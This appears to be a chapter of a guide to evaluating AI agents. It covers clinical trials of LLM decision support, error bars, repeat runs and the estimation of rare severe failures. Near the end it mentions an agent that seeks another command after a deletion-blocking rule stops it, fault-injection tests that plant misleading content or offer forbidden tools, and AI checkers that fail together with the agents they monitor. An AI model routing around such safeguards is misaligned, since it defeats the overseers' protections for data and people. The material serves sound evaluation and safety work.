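Only a trial in which the system affects care can show whether patients do better, and its designers have to choose which outcomes to measure. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off between the outcomes that matter most, such as deaths, which have many other causes, and those easiest to attribute to the model, which may matter less to patients.

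The largest of the trials described here took place in 16 primary care clinics that Penda Health runs in Kenya. It tested AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check clinical officers' notes as they work and warns them of possible errors, but doesn't act on the record. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

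| | With the tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the raw result, probably because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other. Agweyu and colleagues concluded that the tool was safe but had not reduced treatment failure, and that any benefit is probably modest.

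The model cost about four cents per patient, so even a modest benefit could be worth having. The trial's best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, which would mean about $8 in model fees for each failure avoided. But the data are also consistent with no benefit.

The tool clearly improved the written record. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that experts would judge a treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher with the tool, and diagnoses and notes improved by similar amounts. In an earlier study of the same tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in visits that used it. These gains didn't clearly improve patients' outcomes, perhaps partly because most people in primary care recover even after an imperfect visit. Failures occurred in only about 2% of visits, which left little room for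 improvement.

The 14-day limit could also have hidden some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer said she would have missed a child's heart problem without the tool. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. If she had sent him home, the harm might not have appeared for months.

Clinicians in Kenya often ignored good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious alert and judged its advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% and partly in 57%. The experts judged that 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Health workers in Nigeria had instead struggled to tell good advice from bad.

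Other systems are moving through similar stages. Google tested its diagnostic chatbot first on cases and then in conversations with actors playing patients. A feasibility study at one medical centre followed, and one of its safety measures was how often a supervisor had to interrupt. The company has since announced a larger trial, described in Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compares a product that helps patients prepare for an appointment with a more basic chatbot. The product's makers call it an agent, but like Google's chatbot it mainly holds conversations, so these studies can reveal little about an agent that creates orders.

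Research on medical agents still relies mostly on weaker kinds of evidence. Fan and colleagues reviewed 557 studies published up to July 2026 and found that public benchmarks, simulations, old patient data and small expert reviews dominated. Researchers measured safety and effects on clinical work less consistently than performance on the task.

The medical group could run its own trial by giving the drafting agent to 25 of its 50 clinicians at random. Injuries would be too rare to compare, but the group could compare how many serious errors went uncaught in each set of clinicians' notes. At the rates assumed earlier (serious errors in 2% of notes, 80% of them caught, and one in 100 of the rest injuring someone), the 100,000 notes a year from the 25 clinicians with the agent would contain about 400 uncaught serious errors and lead to about four injuries. To find such errors, the medical group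 could look for orders cancelled or corrected within a few days of signing, and have clinicians check a random sample of notes from both sets of clinicians for errors nobody had noticed.

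## How many tasks and repeat runs an estimate needs

GPT-5.5's success rate of 46.3% on PhysicianBench came from 100 tasks with three runs each. Another 100 tasks of the same kind could easily have given 42% or 51%. How far a deployer can trust such a figure depends on the number of tasks, the number of runs per task and how much the results varied.

### The margin of error of an average

Suppose the dependency-update agent's owners collect 100 past updates that broke their code, let the agent try each one once, and find that it succeeds on 70. These updates are a sample of all the difficult updates the agent might face, and another sample might have given 66 successes or 75. The standard error is the typical size of such chance differences. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for results that are either a success or a failure:

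Standard error = √(p(1 − p) / m)

Here p is the observed success rate and m is the number of tasks. For 70 successes in 100 tasks, the standard error is 4.6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate, so it runs from 61% to 79%. If many teams each drew their own 100 updates and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the agent's true success rate.

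Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks. The margin is about 4.5 points with 400 tasks and 3 points with about 900. The formula is unreliable when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. For an agent that succeeded on all 100 tasks, it gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the agent never fails. Estimating rare failures therefore needs a different method.

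Grader errors widen the margin of error. If the tests pass 95% of correct work and 30% of wrong work, correcting the score means dividing the margin by 0.65 (0.95 − 0.30), so a 9-point margin becomes 14 points. The 14 points don't include any uncertainty about the 95% and 30% figures.

### Differences between tasks and between runs

The owners could also run each of their 100 tasks five times. To see how much this would help, they need to split the variance, which is the square of the standard error, into two parts:

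Variance of the average = B/m + W/(mk)

An evaluation has m tasks with k runs each. B is the variance in the agent's success rate between tasks. W is the variance in its results between runs of the same task, averaged over all tasks. If q is the success rate on a single task, W is the average of q(1 − q). B and W add up to p(1 − p), where p is the overall success rate, so their sum is 0.21 for an agent that succeeds 70% of the time.

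The steady and erratic agents, which both succeed in 80% of runs, are the two extremes. The steady agent has a B of 0.16 and a W of 0, so repeating a task adds no information. The erratic agent has a B of 0 and a W of 0.16, so repeating a task improves the estimate of its average as much as adding a new task does.

An agent with a 70% success rate might have a B of 0.14 and a W of 0.07. The table shows the standard error of its estimated success rate, in percentage points, when its owners use their runs to repeat tasks and when they use them to add new ones.

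| Total runs | 100 tasks, repeated | New tasks, one run each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 200 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 500 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 1.4 |

Five runs per task instead of one cut the standard error only from 4.6 to 3.9 points. No number of repeats could bring it below 3.7, because repeats don't reduce B/m, the part of the variance that comes from differences between tasks.

Treating 500 runs of 100 tasks as 500 separate tasks would give a standard error of 2.0 points, about half the true figure. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives the correct split but also recommends a confidence interval that pools the runs in this way.

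B and W vary a lot in practice. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with five runs per problem for each of two prompts. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. W was about a third of B for the median model, so even unlimited repeats would have narrowed its confidence interval by only 14%, and no model's by more than 23%. In each run the model wrote a single answer, with less randomness in its choice of words than many evaluations use.

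Agents tend to vary more. Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each GAIA question. The ratio of W to B ranged from about 0.3 for GPT-5 on the easiest questions to 2.3 for GPT-4o on the hardest. The 2.3 is uncertain because there were only 26 of the hardest questions and GPT-4o answered 6.6% of them correctly. GPT-5.5 scored 46.3% on PhysicianBench, and its likely pattern of successes gives a ratio of about 0.8 and a 95% margin of about 8 points around that score.

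*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested coding agents built from three open models and two scaffolds on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each setup was repeated ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. An agent's best and worst scores across the ten repeats differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The paper's figures imply that W was about a third of B for the strongest model, Devstral-2, in one scaffold, and about equal to B for a weaker model in the other.

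Turning off a model's random choice of words may not reduce W. When Bjarnason and colleagues tried it, the scores varied about as much as before. Miller advises against it because the agent tested would no longer be the one in use, and because some of the variation may move from W to B. For example, a model that gets one question right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time may, with the randomness off, always get the first right and the second wrong, which makes the questions look more different than they are.

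An owner can estimate W by running each task twice in a pilot and halving the share of tasks on which the two runs disagree. If they disagree on 14% of tasks, the estimate of W is 0.07. Subtracting W from the overall p(1 − p) gives a good approximation of B.

### The best number of repeats

The earlier table makes new tasks look better than repeats in every case, but it ignores the cost of building them. Let T be the cost of building one task and R the cost of one run, including grading. A budget G then pays for G / (T + kR) tasks with k runs each, and the variance becomes

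Variance = (B + W/k) × (T + kR) / G

Multiplying out the brackets gives BT + WR + BRk + WT/k, all divided by G. Only BRk and WT/k depend on the number of repeats. BRk grows as k increases while WT/k shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens when

k = √((T/R) × (W/B))

If a task costs $60 to build and an agent's W/B is one half, the best number of runs per task is about eight when a run costs $0.50 and one when a run costs $30. The table shows how many tasks $6,000 would pay for at each run price, with the standard error in points.

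| Runs per task | Tasks at $0.50 a run | Standard error | Tasks at $30 a run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 4.6 | 66 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 97 | 4.1 | 40 | 6.4 |
| 8 | 93 | 4.0 | 20 | 8.6 |
| 20 | 85 | 4.1 | 9 | 12.6 |

Rough guesses at the costs and at W/B are good enough when runs are cheap, because anything from three to twenty repeats gives almost the same precision. If runs are expensive, too many repeats can more than double the standard error.

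Clinical researchers use the same rule to decide how many measurements to take from each patient. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* gives an example in which recruiting a patient costs 60 units and each measurement costs 10. The rule gives 3.7 measurements per patient. A trial with four would cost 8,400 units, compared with 12,180 for an equally precise trial with one.

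The rule also helps explain why clinical tests differ so much in how often they repeat a case. For Hyperscribe, clinicians wrote a rubric once for each case, and scoring another note against it took little extra work, so ten notes per case was reasonable. If a clinician had to read and grade every note, R would be much higher, and one or two notes per case would probably be better.

If the tasks already exist, as with a public benchmark, T is zero and each run should go to a new task until every task has been run once. Any further runs are then repeats. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, when B is five times W, dividing 400 runs among 100 tasks gives a standard error 68% lower than dividing them among 10.

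Some benchmark makers run each model only once. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, did so following the earlier OSWorld benchmark. The paper suggests that OSWorld's creators chose a single run because each could cost thousands of dollars per model and they expected scores on more than 300 tasks to vary little between runs. The cost is a good reason to stop at one run, but the variation isn't negligible. With 300 tasks and a W of 0.07, differences between runs alone give a standard error of 1.5 points for each model's score and 2.2 points for the gap between two models.

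The formula gives the k that makes the average most precise, but an owner might also want other measures. Calculating W or a consistency score takes more than one run per task, and estimating pass^8 (the chance that all eight runs at a task succeed) takes at least eight. Zhou and colleagues consider the need for such measures a better reason to repeat tasks than precision, and they recommend a pilot with two or three runs. If the formula gives a k of 1, an owner could therefore run most tasks once and a random sample several times.

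### Certifying a score on a fixed set of tasks

So far the aim has been to predict an agent's accuracy on new tasks, which NIST calls generalized accuracy. Sometimes an owner needs only the agent's score on one particular set of tasks, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy. For example, company rules might require 90% on an internal test suite before release. Because these tasks are not sampled from a larger pool, B doesn't contribute to the variance, which is W/(mk).

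One run per task isn't enough to estimate W. If an agent succeeds on 70% of 880 tasks, it might get the same result on each task every time, in which case 70% is exactly right. Its results might also vary enough between runs that the score would typically move by 1.5 points if the owner ran the suite again. A valid interval has to allow for both possibilities. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) prove in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* that this problem affects any method that uses one run per task. Even if a single run gives the right score, the owner needs repeat runs to show that it is right.

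The proposed solution is to repeat a random sample of the tasks and count how often the two runs disagree. The test used 880 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, with five recorded results per problem for each of 16 model configurations. The aim was to estimate each configuration's average over all 4,400 results from only 1,100 of them. The method used one result from every problem and a second from 220 problems. The comparison method drew 1,100 of the 4,400 results at random.

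At the same 95% confidence level, the new method gave narrower intervals on average for 15 of the 16 configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. Some of the improvement came from covering every problem, and some came from using the disagreement count. Without that count, the same results gave intervals more than twice as wide. To get an interval 4 points wide, the median configuration needed 1,100 results with the new method and 1,760 with random sampling.

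The method works well when runs usually agree. In the median configuration, all five results were the same on 89% of the problems. But the models tested date from 2025 or earlier and wrote single answers. When Cheng and colleagues tried the method on coding-agent runs recorded by Bjarnason's team, combining up to two attempts into each result, it gave narrower intervals than random sampling in only 6 of 144 conditions. For now, agent owners can use the idea of repeating a sample of tasks, but they should not expect the 30% saving.

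### Comparing two agents

Many evaluations have to decide between two agents, or between an agent and its next version. If both attempt the same tasks, their owners can compare them task by task, which is called a paired comparison. Suppose two models for the dependency-update agent attempt the same 100 updates, with these results:

| | Model B succeeds | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model A succeeds | 60 | 15 |
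| Model A fails | 5 | 20 |

Model A succeeds on 75 updates and model B on 65. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives a 95% interval of −3 to 23 points for A's lead, so the owners couldn't rule out that B is better. But the models had the same result on 80 of the updates, and a paired comparison, which uses the difference on each update, narrows the interval to about 1 to 19 points. McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend for such data, uses only the 20 updates on which one model succeeded and the other failed. These split 15 to 5 in A's favor, and if the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time.

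Pairing removes the part of B that the two agents share, because an update that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. It doesn't remove W, since each agent's runs vary independently. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that run-to-run variation is typically the larger part of what remains. Repeats are therefore more useful for comparing two agents than for scoring one. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang gives these figures for the smallest difference between two typical models that would count as statistically significant:

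| | One run per problem | Average of many runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 11 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 8 points | 2–4 points |

In a comparison of two versions of the same model, trained separately from a shared starting point, the standard error on SWE-bench Verified from run-to-run variation was about six times that from differences between tasks, so the variance was about 36 times as large. Even if each run costs $30 and each task $60, the best number of runs per task is about six for each version, compared with one when measuring a single agent. The same is probably roughly true for a team that has only changed its agent's prompt.

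Miller also gives a formula for the number of tasks needed to detect a difference of a given size, δ. For an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference, it is

m = 7.85 × (D + (W₁ + W₂)/k) / δ²

D is the variance, across tasks, of the true difference between the agents' success rates, and W₁ and W₂ are their run-to-run variances. Miller's example sets D to 1/9 and ignores run-to-run variation, so finding a 3-point difference takes about 969 tasks. If W₁ and W₂ are both 0.07, it takes about 2,200 tasks when each agent runs each task once, or 1,200 when each runs it five times. A 10-point difference takes about 200 tasks with one run or 110 with five. A company with 100 tasks of its own can therefore expect to notice large differences between agents but not small ones, unless the agents are very similar.

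Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical level of variation they found, detecting a 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These figures are for differences on the benchmark's 500 tasks. A team that wants to know whether the improvement would carry over to other tasks also needs to allow for D.

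Repeat runs can't correct an error that affects every run in the same way. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, changing only the available computing resources moved scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, by 6 points. A team that tests its old agent on one machine and its new agent on a faster one could mistake the machine's effect for progress, however many runs it does. Both agents should be tested on the same setup, preferably the one planned for production.

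### Tasks that resemble each other

All the formulas above assume that tasks are independent, meaning that once the agent's general ability is known, its result on one task doesn't help predict its result on another. But real test suites often contain groups of similar tasks, such as several updates involving the same library or several clinical notes about the same patient. If an agent misunderstands how a library works, it will probably fail most of the updates involving that library.

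Medical statisticians deal with the same problem when a trial assigns whole clinics to a treatment, because patients at one clinic tend to have similar results. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard correction, known as the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

Here n is the number of tasks in each group, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative. If the 100 updates cover 20 libraries, with five updates each, and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 2.2. The suite is then as informative as 45 independent tasks, and the margin of error grows from 9 points to 13.

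Miller found that accounting for groups tripled the standard error on a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. The effect could be even larger for NOHARM, whose 1,100 clinical tasks consist of 100 cases plus ten variants of each. If ρ were 0.9, those tasks would be about as informative as 110 independent cases. The variants still help check whether irrelevant details change an agent's advice, but they add little to the precision of its average score.

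A team writing its own tasks should therefore spread them over as many libraries, patients or clinicians as it can. If it can't avoid groups of related tasks, it can average the scores within each group and treat each average as one observation. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for paired and grouped comparisons, can also handle the grouping.

### Deciding before every task has run

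If one agent is far ahead after 50 tasks of a 500-task benchmark, it may not be necessary to run the other 450. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) replayed completed benchmark results to study how early it is safe to stop. For each pair of agents, Huang revealed the task results in many random orders and checked whether partial results led to the same decision as the full benchmark.

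A partial run counted as sufficient only if it reached the wrong decision no more than 5% of the time, left no more than 25% of comparisons undecided, and included every group of tasks, such as the software projects in SWE-bench, roughly in proportion to the group's size. The table shows the smallest sufficient share of tasks for each size of lead the owner wants to detect.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Any lead | More than 5 points | More than 10 points |
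|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (using apps through code) | 585 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| τ-bench | 278 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | About 500 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | About 300 | Over 95% | 55% | 35% |

With a quarter of SWE-bench Verified's tasks, the stopping rule made few wrong decisions but left 94% of comparisons undecided. With 95% of SWE-bench Lite's tasks, it still left 27% undecided. Some of this is due to the strict requirement to cover every software project. When Huang let each project fall one task short of its proportional share, 75% of SWE-bench Lite was enough.

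The "any lead" results may also set too strict a standard. On SWE-bench, Huang treats the ranking from the full benchmark as correct, even if one agent finished a single task ahead. Bjarnason and colleagues found that an agent's score can move by several points when it reruns the same benchmark, so some of those narrow leads are probably luck. A partial run that can't settle such a comparison may have lost nothing useful.

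Running the cheapest tasks first can be misleading. On τ-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks cost 11.5% as much as the whole set, but always included too few tasks from at least one type of customer service. In four of the five comparisons where one agent was actually more than 5 points better, the cheapest quarter did not show the difference. Choosing tasks at random within each type of customer service avoids the problem.

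Before starting, a team should also decide how large a lead would change its decision and when it will look at the results. If it checks after every task and stops as soon as an ordinary 95% interval shows one agent ahead, it will pick a false winner much more than 5% of the time, because each check is another chance for a lead to appear by luck. The dependency-update agent's owners might decide that a new model must be at least 5 points better to justify the work of switching, and check only after 100, 200 and 400 updates, with a stricter confidence level at the first two checks.

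## What testing can show about rare, severe failures

A team can measure an agent's average success rate precisely and still learn little about rare harm. Suppose two versions of the dependency-update agent each succeed on 95% of updates. One version's failures are all build errors that engineers repair in minutes. In the other version, one failure in 50 corrupts customer data, which amounts to 0.1% of all updates, or about five a year. A test on 300 updates would probably miss the difference, because the worse version has a 74% chance of corrupting nothing in that many runs. Weighting failures by severity doesn't help if no severe failure occurs during the test.

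### What a clean record can prove

If an agent has probability p of failing severely in each run, and runs are independent, the chance of no severe failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. When p is 1%, that chance is 37% for 100 runs and just under 5% for 299. After 299 runs without a severe failure, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the agent's severe failure rate is below 1%, since an agent with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of that result.

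Setting the chance to 5% gives the upper limit for any number of clean runs:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Doctors call the result the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication from an operation, provided they have data on more than 30 patients.

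The table applies the rule to the two running examples. The figures for notes count errors in drafts, before a clinician has checked them.

| Clean runs | Severe failure rate is below | Limit for 5,000 updates a year | Limit for 200,000 notes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1% | 50 | 2,000 |
| About 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 | 200 |
| About 30,000 | 0.01% | One every two years | 20 |

To show that an agent will average less than one severe failure a year, its owners need to test it on about three times as many tasks as it handles in a year and see no severe failures. That means 15,000 updates or 600,000 notes.

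The upper limit is the highest failure rate that is still plausible given the results, and the true rate is probably lower. Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make some side effects look more common than they are. Similarly, an owner who used the upper limit to forecast yearly harm could overestimate the harm and reject a good agent.

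*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends a Bayesian estimate instead. This method starts with a prior, which states how likely each failure rate seemed before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, 299 clean runs give an expected rate of 0.33%. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice for people who claim no prior knowledge, gives 0.17%. Because changing the prior can roughly halve the estimate, an owner with results from similar agents should use them to set the prior.

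A test that allows no failures also rejects many good agents. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. Even at 0.1%, it would fail the test about one time in four.

A team can instead allow for a failure by planning a longer test. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of failing at most once in 473 runs, so one failure in 473 runs supports the same claim as none in 299.

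| Severe failures seen | Runs to support "below 1%" | "Below 0.1%" | "Below 0.01%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,300 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 773 | 7,800 | 78,000 |

The team has to choose a row of the table before testing starts. If it plans 299 runs but extends the test to 473 when it sees one failure, an agent with a 1% failure rate gets a second chance to pass, and its overall probability of passing rises from 5% to nearly 8%.

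### The limits that software and vehicle engineers found

Safety engineers faced this problem decades ago, with much stricter targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years.

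Fixing bugs along the way doesn't shorten testing enough. In one experiment Butler and Finelli analysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. Extending the trend, they estimated that the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and that finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Testers tend to find first the faults that cause frequent failures, so later fixes remove faults that cause failures less often. In tests of a command and control system, the average time between failures less than quadrupled while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only direct evidence that it hasn't is another long run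 without failures. An agent's owners face the same difficulty whenever they change its prompt or model.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculate that, to an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, a system that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running that long again without failing. If the dependency-update agent merged 5,000 updates in its first year without a severe failure, such an observer would give it only a 50% chance of merging the next 5,000 without one.

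Testing self-driving cars poses the same problem on a different scale. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety relative to human drivers in the United States, who had 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. They converted the distances to times by assuming 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

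| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate is no higher than for human drivers, after driving with none at all | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| Rate is lower, if cars are truly 20% safer (80% chance of showing it) | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

Proving that self-driving cars are somewhat safer than human drivers takes far longer than proving that they are no worse when they have had no accidents. This is because the cars will have some accidents, and their accident rate will be close to that of human drivers. A clinic would have the same difficulty showing that its drafting agent injures slightly fewer patients than unaided clinicians do.

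Strigini has since defended this reasoning in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). He notes that it assumes the system and the way people use it stay the same. That is a big assumption for agents, whose models change every few months. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) treats test evidence as expiring when the model, its data sources or its tools change.

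An agent that acts rarely needs fewer test runs than a flight-control system to support a claim about failures over a given period. A flight-control system handles about ten inputs a second, so a target of one failure in a billion flights means about three failures in every million billion inputs. The dependency-update agent makes only 5,000 updates a year, so its owners could support a claim of less than one severe failure in ten years with 150,000 clean runs. At ten minutes a run, 100 machines would finish in 11 days. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can work for a system that acts rarely and runs quickly. The company would find it harder to collect 150,000 realistic updates that differ from each other.

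### What those fields use besides testing

Since tests alone can't establish very low failure rates, safety engineers combine them with other evidence. The industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate extreme reliability that way, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Littlewood and Strigini list other sources of confidence: simple designs, small changes to designs that already have a good record, mathematical proofs, and safety mechanisms separate from the main system. They find that each helps, but none makes up for what testing can't show. A proof, for instance, applies to a formal description of the system, which may not match the real system. And even if a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, the chance that the next one falls short is still about 8%, assuming nobody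 had any prior view of the method.

Another approach is to design the surrounding system so that safety does not depend on near-perfect software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which plant designers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and had to find any further safety elsewhere. Kalra and Paddock suggest simulations, tests of chosen scenarios and pilot studies, along with regulations that change as evidence comes in.

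For the dependency-update agent, the equivalent of a separate safety mechanism is a fixed rule meant to block any command to delete production data. The rule is far simpler than the agent, so engineers can check it much more thoroughly. Suppose that in tests the agent attempts a deletion in fewer than 0.1% of runs, and the rule stops 99% of deletion commands. If the commands the agent actually tries are no more likely to get past the rule than the ones in the test, data would be deleted in fewer than 0.001% of runs. The rate could be higher if the agent looks for another way after being blocked, because it might find a command that the rule's author overlooked.

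### Searching for failures

To estimate a failure rate, a team needs test tasks that match the mix of real work, but a good agent will handle most of these safely. Tests that concentrate on conditions where failure is likely or would do the most harm are better for finding faults worth fixing.

Stress tests make conditions harder than normal, and fault injection deliberately breaks something. Pan and colleagues describe three ways to speed up the search for failures: running the system more intensively, giving it corrupted or hostile inputs, and making its environment less dependable. For agents, they suggest planting misleading content, corrupting stored memory and offering tools the agent isn't permitted to use. The software company could interrupt a download halfway, or leave a working password for the production database on the test machine, as happened by accident at PocketOS. The medical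 group could test recordings in which the patient mentions an allergy once, in the middle of a story about something else.

A team can't easily use stress tests to estimate how often the agent will fail in normal use. Engineers know roughly how a steel beam's behaviour under a heavy load relates to its behaviour under a light one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software seldom has a comparable measure of stress, because particular combinations of events cause its failures. They regard stress testing mainly as an aid to debugging.

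*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, September 2026) proposes a way to automate the search for severe failures. The method gives each task an impact score, from 1 for looking up information to 5 for an irreversible action. It also keeps a range of plausible failure rates for each task and narrows that range as results come in. Before every run, it draws a random rate from each task's range, multiplies the rate by the impact score, and runs the task with the highest product. A task with few results has a wide range, so it is still run occasionally. A statistical model guides the early choices by predicting failures from features known in advance, such as whether the task involves a payment.

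The method was tested by replaying 824 recorded runs of a GPT-4o agent on 70 airline tasks from τ-bench. Each score in the table is the impact-weighted total of failures found, as a share of the maximum possible in that many runs. The simple rule usually picks the task with the highest product of impact score and observed failure rate.

| Runs | Equal runs per task | Simple rule | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
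| 50 | 24.9% | 82.1% | 86.1% |
| 300 | 37.0% | 82.5% | 90.1% |
| 700 | 81.2% | 99.9% | 99.7% |

With 50 runs, the full method scored 3.5 times as high as treating all tasks equally. It used 2.8% of its runs on tasks that never failed, compared with 34% under equal treatment. The simple rule did nearly as well as the full method, so a small team could get most of the benefit with a spreadsheet.

The experiment doesn't show that the method finds rare failures, because the paper's figures imply that the agent failed more than 40% of runs when they were divided evenly among tasks. The score also counts every repeat of a failure, so rerunning a task the agent has already failed can raise the score without revealing anything new. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more kinds of failure. A search that favours failing tasks will also favour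 tasks with faulty answer keys, which Cuadron and colleagues found in nearly half of τ-bench's original airline tasks. Someone should read the first failure on each task before the search reruns it.

### Why a search doesn't give a failure rate

The same figures imply that about 44 of the 50 runs failed when the full method chose them, compared with about 22 when every task got equal attention. Treating the search results as a failure rate would give 87%, about twice the rate across the whole set of tasks.

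A team can correct for its choice of tasks if it knows how common each kind is in real work:

Overall rate = sum of (share of real work × failure rate) over all kinds of task

Suppose 2% of the company's updates affect its database software. The team tests 500 of those and sees ten severe failures, then tests 500 other updates and sees none. Pooling the results gives a failure rate of 1%. The correct estimate weights each group by its share of all updates, which gives 2% × 2% + 98% × 0%, or 0.04%.

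But 500 clean runs only show that the rate for the other updates is below about 0.6%. Those updates are nearly all of the agent's work, so its overall rate could also be about 0.6%, or 30 severe failures a year. The team can now fix the faults that the search found, but showing that the rate is much lower than 0.6% would take many more runs on ordinary updates.

The correction is less reliable when earlier results determine which task runs next. A task that passes by luck gets few further runs, so its estimated failure rate stays too low. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn against treating a rarely run task as safe. The simplest remedy is to reserve some runs for a random sample of realistic tasks, estimate the failure rate from that sample alone, and use the remaining runs to search for failures.

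### What breaks the bound

Even for a random sample, the 3/n limit applies only to the mix of work in the test. For example, 3,000 clean runs might support a rate below 0.1%. But if 1% of real updates are of a kind missing from the test, and the agent fails badly on half of those, its true rate is at least 0.5%. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends specifying what any claim of dependability covers and under which conditions. For the dependency-update agent, the claim might be "below 0.1% for minor updates to Python libraries, with this model and these permissions".

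Runs also have to be independent. If the agent either always or never fails severely on a given task, 300 runs spread across 30 tasks provide only as much evidence as 30 runs, and seeing no severe failures supports a rate below about 10% instead of 1%.

An agent and whatever checks its work can also have correlated failures. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 separately written versions of the same program failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Pan and colleagues cite recent evidence that agents built on the same model also tend to fail together. If an agent makes a severe error in 1% of runs and a second agent misses 10% of errors, then 0.1% of runs would end in an uncaught error if their failures were independent. If the second agent instead misses half of the errors that the first one makes, 0.5% of runs end in an uncaught error.

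A clean record also depends on the grader detecting harm. When a study reports that a treatment caused no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If a grader detects a share g of severe failures, the limit becomes 3/(n × g), so with a grader that misses half, 299 clean runs support only the claim that the severe failure rate is below 2%. Graders may detect a smaller share of severe failures than of ordinary ones. For example, a grader that checks only whether an update works would miss that the agent also copied customer data to a public server.

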